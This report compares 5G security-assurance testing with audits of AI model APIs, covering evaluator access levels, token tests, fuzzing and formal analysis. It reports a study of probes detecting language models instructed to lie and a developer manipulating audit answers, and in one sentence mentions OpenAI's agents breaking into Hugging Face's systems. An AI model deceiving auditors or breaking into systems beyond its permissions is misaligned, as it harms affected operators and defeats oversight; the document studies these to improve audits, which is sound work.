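Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer has. A customer who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or has been trained not to use it, but an evaluator can find out by testing a version without safety training.

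The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. But outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies because they think it unlikely to create significant security risks. They note that companies have provided parts of it before, including fine-tuning and log probabilities. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

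The paper also concludes that the different kinds of access "do not appear to be substitutable." Someone without access to the model's internals may miss a backdoor even with the full training data. But it suggests that log probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation, because they give more precise estimates from fewer samples. Experiments are needed to determine how much one resource can replace another.

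### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran such an experiment. They varied three resources: the level of access $\ell$, the number of queries $n$ and the auditor's computing power $p$. For each combination they trained a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor sees into a verdict. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe served as the measure of computing power. If $P$ is the best audit quality they could reach, two bundles of resources are interchangeable when

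$$P(\ell_1, n_1, p_1) = P(\ell_2, n_2, p_2)$$

The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added its raw scores or log probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers (the stages of calculation inside the model), starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
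|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer that returns the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

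In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from access makes sense because the estimate depends on average outputs, which an auditor can already see with black-box queries.

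The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. A dishonest developer answered each query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while keeping the apparent confidence similar. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. With yes-or-no predictions alone, the score stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters the auditor had. Raw scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

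For lie detection, the language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe judged each reply without seeing those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. On average, then, thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing hidden layer. On the Mistral model, extra data could make up for it entirely, though access to deeper layers also kept improving that model's results.

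These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but 0.67 on others. In one of these other kinds, a model picks a different answer from its usual one when the user has harmful aims. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on it. More access or more training data sometimes lowered scores on the other kinds, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the kind of lie they had trained on.

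The design has other limits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features and artificial data. The lie detector needed transcripts already labelled as honest or deceptive, which an auditor of a new model may not have. The plotted curves show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. However, a better method might get more from the same resources. Access stopped at hidden layers, so the study did not measure the value of fine-tuning, gradients or training data. None of the tasks concerned dangerous capabilities.

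The results still explain much of the disagreement with Charnock and colleagues. Queries can substitute for access when the auditor wants to measure outputs, such as an error rate or a gap between groups, but they are a poor substitute when the auditor wants to know how an output came about. A commissioner should therefore settle the audit questions before negotiating access. A company that refuses to show hidden layers might agree to a larger query allowance, which would be a fair exchange for a bias audit but a bad one for detecting manipulated evidence.

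### Companies' objections and possible safeguards

The European Commission can legally demand access, but a private auditor usually needs the company's consent. Companies may restrict access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

One objection is that access exposes trade secrets. Log probabilities can reveal the size of a model's layers, and activations or gradients may help someone reconstruct part of its weights. Training data and logs can contain personal information. A leaked list of filter weaknesses or a stolen model without safety training would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge between them, and supervising access takes staff time. Companies have some legal grounds for limiting access. Cen and Alur point out that California's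 privacy act does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in risk assessments, and that EU data-protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate.

Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- **A research API** lets auditors run white-box experiments while the weights stay on the company's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one.
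- **A secure room** at the company gives auditors full access on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors.
- **Legal duties** cover confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

None of these is complete. A research API may leak more than its designers expect, since even a product of weights and activations can allow reconstruction. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves as another way to protect both sides, but these still require all parties to be online at once. They believe, based on published work and expert discussions, that existing safeguards can contain the risks of AL2, but nobody has measured those risks.

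HCSEC combined the physical and legal approaches. Huawei approved the building as fit to hold all its source code, and the staff were vetted specialists. But the arrangement required a permanent team for a single vendor, and clearance for a new recruit typically took six months. An AI evaluation that lasts 20 business days leaves no time for that, so a similar scheme would need a standing pool of cleared auditors.

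### What source code shows and weights do not

HCSEC's reviewers could point to the line of code that swapped a safe function for an unsafe one. They could also count the unsafe calls, which made up about 11% of direct calls to memory-copying functions on one circuit board that handled outside traffic. Huawei could correct the line, and a reviewer could check the correction by reading it.

A model's weights contain no such line, so auditors have to rely on measurements. The lie-detection probes scored each reply, but the scores were unreliable on unfamiliar lies and did not identify anything a developer could fix. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem.

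They argue that a model's internals can nevertheless provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a model flatters users according to their politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than a set of even-handed answers. It is not proof, because a different classifier might succeed.

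White-box access to a model is therefore more like having better measuring instruments than like having source code. The serving stack's gateway, permission checks and inference engine, however, are ordinary programs, and reviewers can read their source code as HCSEC read Huawei's. None of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels includes that code, because they designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. A commissioner who wants a security audit has to ask for it separately, along with evidence that the deployed system runs the code that was inspected.

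## Writing test cases that a product can fail

A tester with enough access still needs a statement of what the product should do that is precise enough to tell a wrong response from a right one. 3GPP divides this work among three documents. Its threat catalogue (TR 33.926) describes what an attacker could gain if a product lacked a particular protection, its security architecture (TS 33.501) contains the requirement that prevents this, and its test catalogue (TS 33.117) explains how a laboratory checks the requirement. Each test cites the requirement and the threat behind it, so a reader can trace the links in either direction.

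### From a threat to a refusal

The test of access tokens is a good example. 3GPP's *Living document to TR 33.926* (2026), a draft revision of the threat catalogue, lists what could happen if a network function checked tokens incorrectly. An attacker who altered a token could call services or reach network slices that the original did not cover. The attacker could also block a legitimate caller by swapping the permitted service for an unavailable one, or reuse an expired token. 3GPP classes these threats under four of the six headings in the STRIDE checklist, including elevation of privilege and denial of service.

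3GPP's *13.4 Authorization of NF service access*, a clause of the security architecture, contains the matching requirement, which lists the checks a function must make before it acts on a token. The clause also allows the NRF to protect a token with a code computed from a shared secret instead of a signature.

To test a UDM against this requirement, 3GPP specifies these preconditions:

- The UDM and a real or simulated caller have already authenticated each other.
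- The tester can reach the interface between them.
- The tester holds the NRF's private signing key or the shared secret, and the UDM has the matching key.
- The tester knows which optional token fields the UDM supports.

Without the signing key, a tester could only produce altered tokens with invalid signatures, so the UDM could reject them without checking the altered field.

| Case | What is wrong with the request | Applies to |
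|---|---|---|
| A | It has no token | Every product |
| B | The signature is wrong, for example a random value | Every product |
| C | The token is for a different function or type of function | Every product |
| D | The permitted service does not match the requested operation | Every product |
| E | The token has expired | Every product |
| F | The token lists types of slice that the product does not serve | Products that support the field |
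| G | The token lists particular slices that the product does not serve | Products that support the field |
| H | The token names a different set of interchangeable functions | Products that support the field |
| I | The permitted data or actions do not match the request | Products that support the field |

The expected result in all nine cases is that the UDM refuses the request with an OAuth error. The tester keeps evidence, such as a packet trace (a recording of the messages on the interface), so that a reviewer can check the verdict without repeating the test.

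None of the nine cases uses a correct token, so a UDM that refused every request would pass them all. 3GPP relies on its general rule that the product must be working before testing starts. Its TLS encryption test is better designed in this respect, because the laboratory checks both that the product connects using every mandatory protocol version and cipher combination and that it refuses the forbidden ones. Adding a valid token to the token test would take one extra request.

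3GPP defines some refusals more exactly than others. When a function rejects the signed statement that a caller can send through a proxy, 3GPP's *6.7 Security Mechanisms* specifies the web error "403 Forbidden" with the cause "CCA_VERIFICATION_FAILURE". A tester who sees that cause knows the signed statement was the problem. For tokens, the test catalogue refers only to the general OAuth standard, so a refusal in case C could come from some other check.

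### Requirements without a test

In August 2025 the US National Security Agency and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wrote in a 3GPP proposal, *Add test case on access token subject verification* (2025), that none of the nine cases in the token test checks whom the token was issued to. A UDM could therefore skip the required comparison with the caller's TLS certificate, pass all nine cases and then accept a stolen token from any function able to connect to it.

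They proposed one new case for direct calls and another for calls that include the caller's signed statement. The gap may exist because the requirements grew after 3GPP wrote the test. A Release 18 text of the clause includes the comparison with the signed statement as an optional check but lacks the comparison with the certificate. The draft threat catalogue of February 2026 adds the corresponding threat, in which an attacker reuses another caller's token.

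The new cases would become F and G, and the current F to I would become H to K. A report that a product "passed case F" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the version number of the test catalogue.

MITRE found a related gap in the tests for the NRF, the function that issues tokens. 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR for 33.518 on New TC on NRF access token request* (2025) notes that no test covered how the NRF checks the details in a token request. An NRF that skipped those checks could issue a genuine token to a function that wasn't entitled to it. The UDM would then be correct to accept the token, so no test of the UDM could expose the fault.

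A line-by-line comparison of the requirements with the tests is enough to find gaps like these, without access to any product. Auditors of AI model APIs can make the same comparison before an audit begins and list every requirement that no test covers.

### Phones and network equipment

A core function with a full set of SCAS passes may not conform to 3GPP's specifications, though buyers could easily assume that it does. Certification is better evidence of conformance for phones, because 3GPP writes a separate series of conformance tests for them, and industry bodies such as the Global Certification Forum (GCF) use these tests when they certify devices. GCF (2026) reports certifying 674 devices in 2025, up from 574 the year before. Wireless modules, the radio components built into other equipment, made up 43.2% of the total and smartphones 30.7%.

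For network elements, 3GPP saw "no need to develop test specifications" of this kind and trusts vendors to run their own tests. The SCAS tests that it derived from its specifications are meant to cover security requirements that need special attention, including those that ordinary testing may miss, such as how a product handles errors and what it must never do. An ordinary test of the UDM would probably check that a valid token works, but might not include an expired one. 3GPP does not intend the SCAS tests to be exhaustive, even for its own security procedures.

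The catalogue also contains tests that do not come from 3GPP's specifications, such as tests of password rules, logging, unused software and open network ports. Several cite only "industry best practice" as the source of the requirement. A buyer who wants evidence about the rest of a product's behaviour has to ask for the vendor's own test records.

### When the response is not the one the test foresaw

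Even when a test is written in detail, the tester may still have to decide whether the product passed. In *5G Security Assurance*, Mancini, Cannella and colleagues (2025) ran the same timing test on three open-source cores. Several of the researchers work for Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, which is defining the country's procedures for evaluating 5G equipment.

The test checks the AMF, which handles a phone's registration. Phones and networks keep sequence numbers so that nobody can replay an old authentication message. If the numbers get out of sync, the phone reports a failure, and the AMF requests a new challenge from the authentication function. The tester delays the reply for 15 seconds, long enough for a timer to expire. To pass, the AMF must not start a new authentication until the timer has expired and it has processed the delayed reply.

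The AMF in free5GC did exactly this and passed, though the test covers only timing, and free5GC has separately had a fault in its token checks. In Open5GS, the AMF's web client gave up after about 10 seconds, and the AMF sent the phone a rejection that the test description does not mention. The cause given in the rejection allowed the phone to register again, and authentication then succeeded. Mancini and colleagues counted this as a pass because a new authentication request followed the timeout, but they ask whether the test is still valid when the messages depart from the expected sequence. A stricter laboratory could justify failing Open5GS because its AMF abandoned the procedure that the test was meant to examine.

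OpenAirInterface failed because its AMF timed out after one second and rejected the phone as an "Illegal UE", meaning a device not allowed on the network. The phone did not try again, so a legitimate subscriber lost service.

The order of events was hard to establish. Clocks on different machines drift apart, and network delays may make messages arrive late even for a tester who uses a single clock. Mancini and colleagues routed the traffic through proxies that could hold each message until the test controller had recorded it. They also used the content of the messages as evidence. A proper new authentication request contains a fresh challenge, so an AMF that repeated the old challenge must have acted too early.

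The written tests omitted some necessary steps. In another AMF test, the tester has to work out that the phone must first register and deregister to obtain a valid temporary identity. The researchers also found that some accepted kinds of evidence are more useful than others. Screenshots have no standard form, and logs vary between products and may omit what the tester needs. Packet traces record the exchange directly, but the tester often has to decrypt the traffic first.

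In a 2023 presentation on the GSMA's scheme, *NESAS Update*, Leadbeater said that test laboratories and regulators had found gaps and inconsistencies in the SCAS documents. These problems matter for accreditation because the laboratory standard ISO 17025 requires reproducible results. Leadbeater also warned that regulators might write their own national requirements if quality did not improve. The GSMA now expects every test case to state its purpose, preconditions, execution steps, expected results and format of evidence.

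Two years later, 3GPP's *Living document to TS 33.117* (2025) collected proposed corrections from vendors, an operator and government agencies. They include these faults:

| Fault in the written test | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| The title covers unnecessary and insecure services, but the steps check only whether services are necessary | Some laboratories check security in their own way and others do not check it at all |
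| The tester configures an interface by IP address without naming a port | A product passes although a service is reachable through another port |
| The steps call for a web server's configuration file, which some products do not have | A secure product fails |
| The test lists rules for data formats but gives no steps or exact results | Different testers reach different verdicts |
| The wording includes "sufficient", "suitable" and "huge amount of" | Each tester decides what the words mean |

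The proposed remedy for the data formats is to split one test into four and specify the status code the product should return in each.

3GPP still leaves testers some discretion. Because tools change faster than specifications, a tester may depart from the written steps if the substitute test covers at least as much. The tester has to show that the tool is suitable and that they used it. 3GPP prefers tools that other testers can obtain, but it permits a vendor's own tool under quality controls and allows testing in the vendor's laboratory. These concessions make more tests possible but also make the result depend more on the vendor.

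### API schemas and permissions

An AI auditor has no equivalent of the 3GPP specifications, but can assemble requirements from several places. The provider's API documentation is the easiest starting point. It normally states which fields a request may contain, what each type of key permits and which errors the API returns. Most of the token test carries over directly:

| 5G token test | Similar test of a model API |
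|---|---|
| No token | No API key |
| Bad signature | An invented or altered key |
| Token for another function | A key for another project |
| Wrong service | A key without permission for the operation |
| Expired token | An expired or withdrawn key |

In each case the API should return the documented error and the model should produce no output. The auditor should also test a valid key as a control. An auditor with two test accounts can also check that neither can open the other's stored files.

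Permissions on tools can be just as clear. If a customer lets a model read a calendar but not change it, the software should block every attempted change, whatever text the model produces. The tester only has to check whether the calendar changed, and doesn't need to judge the model's wording.

Some expected results will still be missing from the provider's documentation. A provider may say that customers can revoke a key, but not how soon the key stops working. The auditor and the provider have to agree on a time limit before the test, because a limit set afterwards could be chosen to fit the result. The provider can also rewrite its documentation at any time, so the auditor should keep a dated copy.

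### ETSI's baseline for AI security

Auditors who want requirements not written by the provider can use ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover stages from design to the disposal of old models. The standard's forerunner, published in April 2025, also had 13 headings, under which ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable principles".

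The provisions vary a great deal in how easily a product or company could fail them:

| ETSI provision | What would clearly fail | What the auditor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a clear, accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities | No published policy | How clear is clear enough |
| Release cryptographic hashes for model components made available to others | A missing or incorrect hash | Little |
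| Tell users before updating a model | An update without earlier notice | How much notice is enough |
| Apply controls against attacks through the API | No controls | Which controls and limits are adequate |
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Nothing, as written | Which attacks, how many attempts and what rate of success to allow |

The provision on hashes is the closest to a SCAS requirement, but it covers only components that the developer makes available to others. It gives an outside auditor no way to identify the weights of a closed model that customers reach through an API. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Logging changes to system prompts and using independent security testers are both recommendations, so a developer can omit either without breaking a requirement.

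Another provision limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. An auditor cannot test this without a list of the permissions the system needs. Under 3GPP's rule, if a test assumes that certain documentation exists, providing it is part of the requirement. An AI auditor could adopt the same rule and treat a missing list as a failure.

ETSI's guide to evaluating systems against the standard is a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development when the standard came out. In January 2026, ETSI also promised a report that would apply the principles to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Until auditors have test cases from such documents, the standard mostly serves the same purpose as 3GPP's security architecture, not its test catalogue.

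A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers automated, continuous assessment. ETSI (2026) argues that occasional audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Automation makes it easier to repeat a test after every update, but someone still has to define what counts as a pass.

### Developers' behaviour documents

Some developers publish documents that describe what a model should say, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. API schemas and security standards don't cover this, so these documents are the closest thing an outside auditor has to a specification of a model's behaviour. But their contents range from firm rules to broad values that the model has to weigh against one another.

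The Model Spec's ranking of instructions can produce a clear expected result. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. An auditor could turn this into a test case with the five parts that the GSMA expects:

- **Purpose:** check that the model follows a developer's instruction when a user contradicts it.
- **Preconditions:** a dated snapshot, recorded settings and a system prompt that requires every answer to be valid JSON.
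- **Steps:** send a harmless question and ask for the answer in ordinary prose. As a control, send the same question without the request for prose.
- **Expected result:** both answers are valid JSON.
- **Evidence:** the full requests and raw responses, with times.

A short program can check the answers. The model's output is partly random, so one correct answer is not enough, and the auditor also has to set the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate.

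"Refuse harmful requests" is much harder to test. The UDM can decide whether to accept a token using only the token, the connection, the request and its own settings. Whether a request to a model is harmful can depend on facts the model does not have. A parent whose child has swallowed some tablets and someone considering suicide may use identical words to ask how much paracetamol is dangerous, but the best response to each is different.

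"Refuse" is also vague. A UDM refuses by returning an error, but a model can decline and still offer safety advice, answer only in general terms, or apologise and then give the information. Two careful reviewers could disagree about which of these count as refusals. If the test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, as would a UDM that rejects every token if it were tested only with invalid ones.

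The auditor can narrow the requirement until a response can clearly fail it. For a particular subject, experts might list information that the model must not provide, and any answer containing an item on the list would fail. The test set should also include similar but harmless requests that the model ought to answer. Reviewers should grade the responses independently and report how often they disagreed. These steps make the test repeatable, but choosing the subjects and forbidden items still requires judgement, and the audit report should identify who chose them.

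A behaviour document also has a weakness as a standard, because the developer under audit wrote it. Vendors help write 3GPP's tests too, but they share the work with other organisations. The sources of the 2025 corrections included the vendor Huawei, Deutsche Telekom, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and the US National Security Agency. An AI developer can change its document alone, so it could turn a failure into a pass by rewriting the rule. The auditor should therefore test against a dated version and report separately any behaviour that the document permits but the commissioner would not accept.

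## What penetration tests of 5G service-based interfaces have found

A test case such as the one for access tokens can only find a fault that somebody expected. Testers who went beyond such cases have found exposed databases, ordinary requests that crash a network function, and rules in 3GPP's specifications that give a caller more access than the operator intended. Almost all the published work concerns open-source cores in laboratories.

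### Scanning and fuzzing in SCAS

SCAS includes three tests of this more open kind. 3GPP's *Basic vulnerability testing requirements*, a clause of the general test catalogue, requires laboratories to run automated security tools against a product's external interfaces. In the Release 16 version, the tester chooses the tools and records their names, versions and settings.

The port scan is the most exact of these tests. The vendor supplies a list of every network service the product offers, with its port and purpose. The tester checks that each service is reasonably necessary, scans the product, and reports any open port missing from the list.

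For the vulnerability scan, a tool compares the product's services with recent records of known vulnerabilities. A match does not automatically fail the product, because the vendor may have a plan to deal with the vulnerability. Scanners also raise false alarms, so the tester investigates suspected ones. If necessary, the tester then tries to agree on a result with the vendor, which is sensible but gives the vendor a say in its own result.

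The last test is fuzzing, which sends a program many unexpected or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. The tester runs the tools "for an amount of time sufficient to be effective", which leaves the duration to the laboratory. 3GPP acknowledges that effective tools for telecom's own protocols are scarce, and a laboratory that cannot get one may explain why in writing. The clause also allows for chance failures at a rate of, for example, 0.1%. A million messages could then produce 1,000 failures, and the tester would have to repeat them to find which ones recur.

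A bigger limitation for service-based interfaces is that this test targets protocol stacks rather than applications. A laboratory could therefore concentrate on the code that handles HTTP/2 and never test the code that looks up a subscriber.

Mancini, Da Canal and Bianchi, in *AMFuzz* (2024), describe SCAS tests as "positive tests", which check whether a product does what the standard requires. They cite a recommendation from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to consider adding negative tests and fuzzing. Their description overlooks the SCAS clause on fuzzing, but that clause sets no duration, coverage target or required tool, so a SCAS report may be based on very little fuzzing.

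### Web-security tools against three open-source cores

Giambartolomei and colleagues treated the 5G core as an ordinary web system. They used the STRIDE checklist to choose nine types of attack, then tried them on Open5GS, free5GC and OpenAirInterface with standard tools such as the port scanner Nmap and the vulnerability scanner Nessus. Five of the nine attacks succeeded on Open5GS and two on free5GC. OpenAirInterface has no web console, so only four attacks applied to it, and two of those succeeded.

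These totals count some weaknesses twice. For example, guessing a password from a dictionary and guessing it by brute force are separate attacks in the study, though both exploit the same weak login. Grouped by underlying weakness, the results look different:

| Weakness | Core | Part affected | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote users can open the database without logging in | Open5GS | Database | 2 |
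| An attacker can guess the login | Open5GS | Web console | 2 |
| The key that signs login sessions is publicly known | Open5GS | Web console | 1 |
| An ordinary account has the administrator's rights | OpenAirInterface | Database | 2 |
| Visitors can read files outside the intended folder | free5GC | Web console | 1 |
| The login page becomes very slow under a flood of traffic | free5GC | Web console | 1 |

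None of the nine successes concerns a service-based interface. The signing key in the table is for the administrator's web console, not the NRF's access tokens. The weaknesses still matter to an operator, since someone who can add, change and delete accounts in the core's database may not need an access token. A SCAS port scan should also catch the open database, either because the vendor left the port off its list or because the tester questions why outsiders need it.

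Giambartolomei and colleagues conclude that free5GC is the most secure of the three. They acknowledge that the faults differ in severity and that they could not test OpenAirInterface in the same way. The ranking holds only for these attacks. free5GC resisted password guessing partly because its developers had written the login details into a stored file, which Giambartolomei and colleagues call poor practice. It also had a serious fault in its token checks that general web tools were unlikely to find.

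### Generating tests from 3GPP's interface files

Chen and colleagues found that token fault by hand, then built a fuzzer, FivGeeFuzz, to search the service-based interfaces systematically. They chose free5GC because it was the only open-source core with working OAuth access control. The fuzzer works as follows:

1. It collects 48 of 3GPP's OpenAPI files, merges the definitions they share and fills in the network addresses of the test system.
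2. It compiles the files into a grammar, a set of rules for building requests with the right fields and types of data.
3. It works out which requests depend on others.
4. RESTler, an open-source tool from Microsoft, sends sequences of requests and varies the contents. It may omit a field, duplicate it, or supply a value of the wrong type.
5. Sequences that succeed become the starting point for longer ones.
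6. A person reproduces each suspected fault and traces it to a cause in the source code.

The order of requests matters because a network function keeps state from earlier requests. To test changes to a data session, the fuzzer has to create one first and reuse its identifier. If it sent requests in random order, the function would reject most of them before reaching the code that might contain a fault. The fuzzer also leaves the essential parts of the access token intact while it varies the rest of the request.

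Mancini and colleagues had the same problem when they fuzzed the AMF from the radio side. During registration, the AMF sends the phone a new challenge and the phone has to return the matching answer, so a tool that replays a recording can't get past that step.

FivGeeFuzz detects faults mainly by the status code in the server's reply. By web convention, a code in the 400s means the caller made a mistake, and 500 means something unexpected went wrong inside the server. If a caller leaves out a field that 3GPP's file lists as optional and gets a 500, the server is at fault. If the caller sends a malformed value, the server should still return a code in the 400s.

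The hand-found fault and the fuzzing campaign together produced eight vulnerabilities:

| Class of fault | Where | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A missing optional field causes a server error | UDM (2), slice-selection function (1) | 3 |
| An invalid value causes a server error | UDM | 2 |
| A "not found" result becomes a server error | UDM | 1 |
| Unsafe conversion between types of data | Policy function | 1 |
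| A token for one service works for another | Library shared by all functions | 1 |

Chen and colleagues classify six of these as runtime panics, in which the code handling a request fails abruptly. For three of the six, however, they describe only a wrong error response, which is less serious than a crashed function. Well-formed requests triggered most of the faults the fuzzer found, so a laboratory doing SCAS testing would have missed those faults if it had sent only malformed messages to the protocol stack.

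The token fault was the most serious. free5GC compared the service permitted by the token with the service requested, but an error-handling mistake let the check pass even when the two differed. The mistake was in a library that every network function used, so it removed the protection across the whole core. For example, an attacker with a token for subscriber data could use it to query the NRF's directory.

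SCAS test case D covers exactly this fault, and a laboratory running it could have exposed the fault with one request. The fuzzer added little here, since its developers already knew about the fault. free5GC had needed someone to run a test that 3GPP had already written. It would probably also have failed case C, in which the token is for a different function, because its tokens did not record the intended receiver.

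The function returned an ordinary successful response rather than a server error, so a tester could recognize the token fault only by knowing that the request should have failed. Once the fuzzer had rediscovered the fault, Chen and colleagues used it to test every service without requesting a new token from the NRF each time. In a core with working token checks, an attacker would need a token for the right service to reach the other seven faults.

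The study covers direct calls within one network, without proxies or roaming. It tested version 4.0.0 of free5GC and confirmed the faults in 4.0.1.

### An AI-led audit of source code

Ramachandran and colleagues start from the view that AI has made it easy to produce suspected faults, while checking them still takes a lot of work. For a 5G core, this means establishing whether the fault is real, whether an attacker can reach it, how it would affect an operator's network, and whether a patch removes every instance. Their method, Drishti, is designed to minimize the work done on suspected faults that turn out to be harmless.

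People choose which types of fault to look for, decide which parts of the core matter most, build the test network and make the final checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus models, versions 4.7 and 4.8, do most of the code reading. They work from a catalogue of 17 code patterns that often lead to vulnerabilities, such as allocating memory based on a length supplied by the sender. A text search finds possible matches, and the model reads the surrounding code to see whether another check makes them safe.

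The researchers adopted this procedure after a mistake in an early audit of free5GC. They reported and patched one fault, but the software still behaved badly under load. They later searched the library systematically for the same pattern and narrowed 89 raw matches to 45 confirmed sites. Eight types of message field at these sites were reachable before a phone had authenticated.

They confirm a suspected fault in up to four stages:

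| Stage | Test environment | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The suspect code on its own | The fault exists |
| 2 | One running network function | An incoming message can trigger it |
| 3 | A whole core with simulated phones and base stations | It disrupts the service |
| 4 | The same core with detailed measurements | How far the damage spreads and how the core recovers |

Ramachandran and colleagues consider only the first stage fully suitable for automation. Later stages require a realistic network and someone who knows which 3GPP procedures ought to work. A fault need not go through all four stages to justify a repair. The second may be enough if one message reliably stops a network function.

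Only one of the three findings from the audits of Open5GS and free5GC concerns a service-based interface. The NRF in Open5GS crashed on receiving a certain malformed message, before checking the caller's authorisation. In the full-core test, all seven registered functions went into error and retry states. About 90 seconds later, the session-management function dropped its connection to the function that forwards subscribers' data. This should have made new data sessions impossible, though the researchers did not try to start one. Requiring mutual TLS would at least limit the attack to callers with a valid certificate.

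The two free5GC findings are on the radio side. One is that a rogue base station can exhaust the AMF's memory. The researchers highlight a test in which the system shut down the AMF after 6.2 seconds, but that test used a 256 MB memory limit and 48 parallel senders. With the same settings on another computer, the shutdown took about 31 seconds, and without a memory limit the AMF survived. The other finding is that a published security patch stopped the original crash but added a check that never worked.

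Standard code-checking tools had missed the memory fault. One produced 35 warnings of a usually harmless kind, and another found no security problem. However, the researchers did not compare Drishti with another audit method or calculate an overall rate of false alarms. The catalogue also did not help find the NRF fault, which the AI-led audit discovered by reading a selected part of the source without a matching pattern. The three findings show that this kind of audit can work, but not that it works better than a skilled reviewer with the same amount of time.

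### Faults in the standard itself

All of these tests look for places where software doesn't do what it should. But a product can follow the specification perfectly and still be insecure if the specification is wrong. In *Formal Analysis of Access Control Mechanism of 5G Core Network*, Akon, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for such faults by testing the specification instead of a product.

They translated 3GPP's Release 17 rules into a mathematical model with five network functions: the NRF, two that call services and two that provide them. Each function has a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. An attacker controls one of the callers and can send any request in its name. A program called a model checker then explores the possible sequences of events and tests whether a security property always holds:

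$$M \models (\sigma \wedge \Psi) \rightarrow \varphi$$

$M$ is the model, including the attacker. $\varphi$ is the property, for example that a function serves a caller only if the function's settings allow the caller's network slice. $\Psi$ contains conditions that rule out impossible networks, and $\sigma$ limits the attacker's powers and excludes violations the researchers have already found. If the statement is false, the checker produces a counterexample, a list of the events that break the property. The researchers study it, exclude it through $\sigma$ and run the checker again.

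Of course, a real core has far more than five functions. Akon and colleagues argue that five are enough to represent most access-control exchanges, because every function uses the same kinds of authorisation check. They do not claim to find every violation. They tested 55 properties on a laptop and found five classes of flaw:

| Flaw | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|
| A token works for functions that should refuse the caller | The NRF can issue a token for a whole type of function when only one of that type accepts the caller |
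| A token still works after the caller loses permission | The receiving function checks the token, not the current permissions |
| Removing a restriction gives a caller more access | An empty list of slices counts as permission for every slice |
| A caller can find functions in slices it does not serve | The NRF may not compare the slices named in a search with the caller's stored profile |
| A caller can read another slice's data | A token for a function that serves two slices does not limit requests to one of them |

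The second row is the clearest example of a flaw that conformance tests cannot find. Suppose an operator withdraws an AMF's permission to use a UDM while the AMF still holds an unexpired token. The token's signature, caller, receiver and permitted service are all correct, so the UDM should accept it under 3GPP's rules. The UDM could therefore pass every case in the token test and still serve an AMF that no longer has permission.

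The first row is more open to argument. A token for "any UDM" also passes the checks on signature, type, service and expiry. SCAS has cases for tokens that list the wrong slice, but those cases do not cover tokens that list none. Whether the standard or the NRF is at fault then depends on whether the NRF should have included the list.

After the GSMA passed on a later report of access-control flaws, 3GPP addressed this in a draft reply in August 2025. *Reply LS to GSMA on CVD-2025-0101* (2025) argues that the NRF includes only authorised slices in a token and omits the list only if the caller may use them all. On that reading, a correct NRF would not issue the dangerous token. But the specification text quoted in the draft says only that the token "may include" a list of slices, so an engineer could reasonably treat the list as optional. The draft also adds a clarifying note and proposes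 similar wording for another case, which suggests that the existing text was not clear enough. 3GPP was still working on the reply in October.

The laboratory evidence for the flaws is uneven. Akon and colleagues showed that free5GC accepted an old token after they had withdrawn the caller's permission. But free5GC was a weak test of the flaws involving slices because it did not implement all the slice checks in the standard, so its failure to keep slices apart is little evidence about products that do implement them. The GSMA's panel of experts gave stronger support by acknowledging the vulnerabilities, and the GSMA lists the researchers in its public acknowledgements.

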